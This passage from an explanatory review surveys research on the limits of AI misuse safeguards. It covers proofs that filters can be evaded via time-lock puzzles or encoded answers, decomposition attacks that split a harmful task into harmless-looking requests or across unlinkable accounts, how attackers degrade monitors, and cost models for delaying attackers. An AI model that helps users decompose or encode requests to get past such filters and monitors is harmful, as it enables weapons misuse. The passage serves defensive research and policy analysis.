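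The proof assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and it does not account for separate classifiers. The experiments also tested attitudes, such as how agreeable the model was, rather than accurate technical help, which no prompt can produce if the model lacks the knowledge. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an outsider could find it easily.

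An attacker needs a longer prompt against a better-aligned model, because its α is smaller. But β was about five times larger in a Llama model with safety training than in one without it, which would shorten the prompt. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out deliberately.

The main proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that if time-lock puzzles exist, some models cannot be protected by any filter that uses much less computing power than the model. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A powerful model could solve a puzzle in a prompt and find a harmful request, while a much faster filter could not tell the prompt from an innocent one.

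Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model behaves like this, so it can't be used to estimate how much effort it would take to evade a real classifier. A second filter could also check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters, but only where harm is hard to judge, as in a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. Plain instructions for making a weapon are easier to recognise. Both results concern filters outside the model, so they don't directly cover probes that read its internal signals.

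*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proved that if a model can write its answers in a code the filter doesn't have the key to, a filter that reads only the answers can't distinguish harmful ones from harmless text. The proof assumes that the model encodes the answer correctly, which may be difficult for a long technical one. It also doesn't apply to a filter that reads both the request and the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

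### Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts

An attacker may not need a jailbreak if the model's rules allow each step of a harmful task. Glukhov and colleagues argued that no filter judging each answer separately can prevent this without making the model much less useful. A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), warns that resistance to jailbreaks can therefore create a false sense of safety.

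*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives a real example. The person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

They also measured how much splitting helps, using 50 difficult biosecurity questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly and 18.7% with the best jailbreak they tried. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers would have been guesses.

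Splitting also has practical limits. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, and a novice may not. A weaker AI model can do some of this work, as it did in Brown and colleagues' tests, but it may make mistakes that a novice can't detect.

A company can respond by examining all of a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For one monitor, that chance rose from 71% when it judged requests separately to 86% when it considered each user's most suspicious requests together. Attackers could still make the monitor much less reliable by hiding their requests among many harmless ones.

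Attackers could also spread the task across several accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the company can't connect those accounts. They proved that the chance of a successful attack approaches 100% if the attacker can keep retrying and the company will wrongly block only a small, fixed share of similar harmless requests.

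Researchers tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. In one experiment, an attacker who learned from seeing which requests the company blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan.

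The proof assumes the attacker can use as many retries and unconnected accounts as the task requires, without counting their cost. Sun and colleagues conclude that companies need measures beyond better monitoring, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

### Making attacks slower, dearer and easier to detect

Security engineers rarely expect to make a system unbreakable. Manufacturers rate some safes by how many minutes they can withstand a burglar with tools, because the safe only has to hold until someone responds. Anthropic similarly considers full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible". It aims to make jailbreaking very difficult and to find the major jailbreaks before criminals do. It also concedes that ordinary software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks.

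Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of computers can break it by running for 24 hours. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

Clymer and colleagues show how to estimate whether the added cost is enough. If a novice can use Q answers a day, a project that needs r answers takes

r/Q + E(r)

days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose that a weapons project needs 100 answers and the novice can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the total is 80.

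Suppose also that the share of would-be attackers willing to continue for t days is e^(−t/40). About 61% would continue for 20 days, but only 14% for 80. The safeguards would then stop about 78% of the projects that would otherwise have been finished.

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls close to zero and this benefit disappears. The company still has some time to respond, because the project takes weeks. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a company that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would have been in time. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

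Making jailbreaks harder is therefore most likely to be enough against a novice's biological weapons project, which needs many answers over a long period. Even then, it works only if the company fixes public jailbreaks quickly and makes banned accounts hard to replace, and the attacker lacks an equally capable model that is easier to jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when the harm follows too quickly for the company to respond. Some cyberattacks fit both descriptions.

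A large reduction may also be too small if the possible harm is extreme. If a model without safeguards created a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, and stopping 78% of attempts would still leave about 2,200. Clymer and colleagues' estimate covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. A government weapons programme could easily wait out a 60-day delay, although its own experts would probably need less help from the model.
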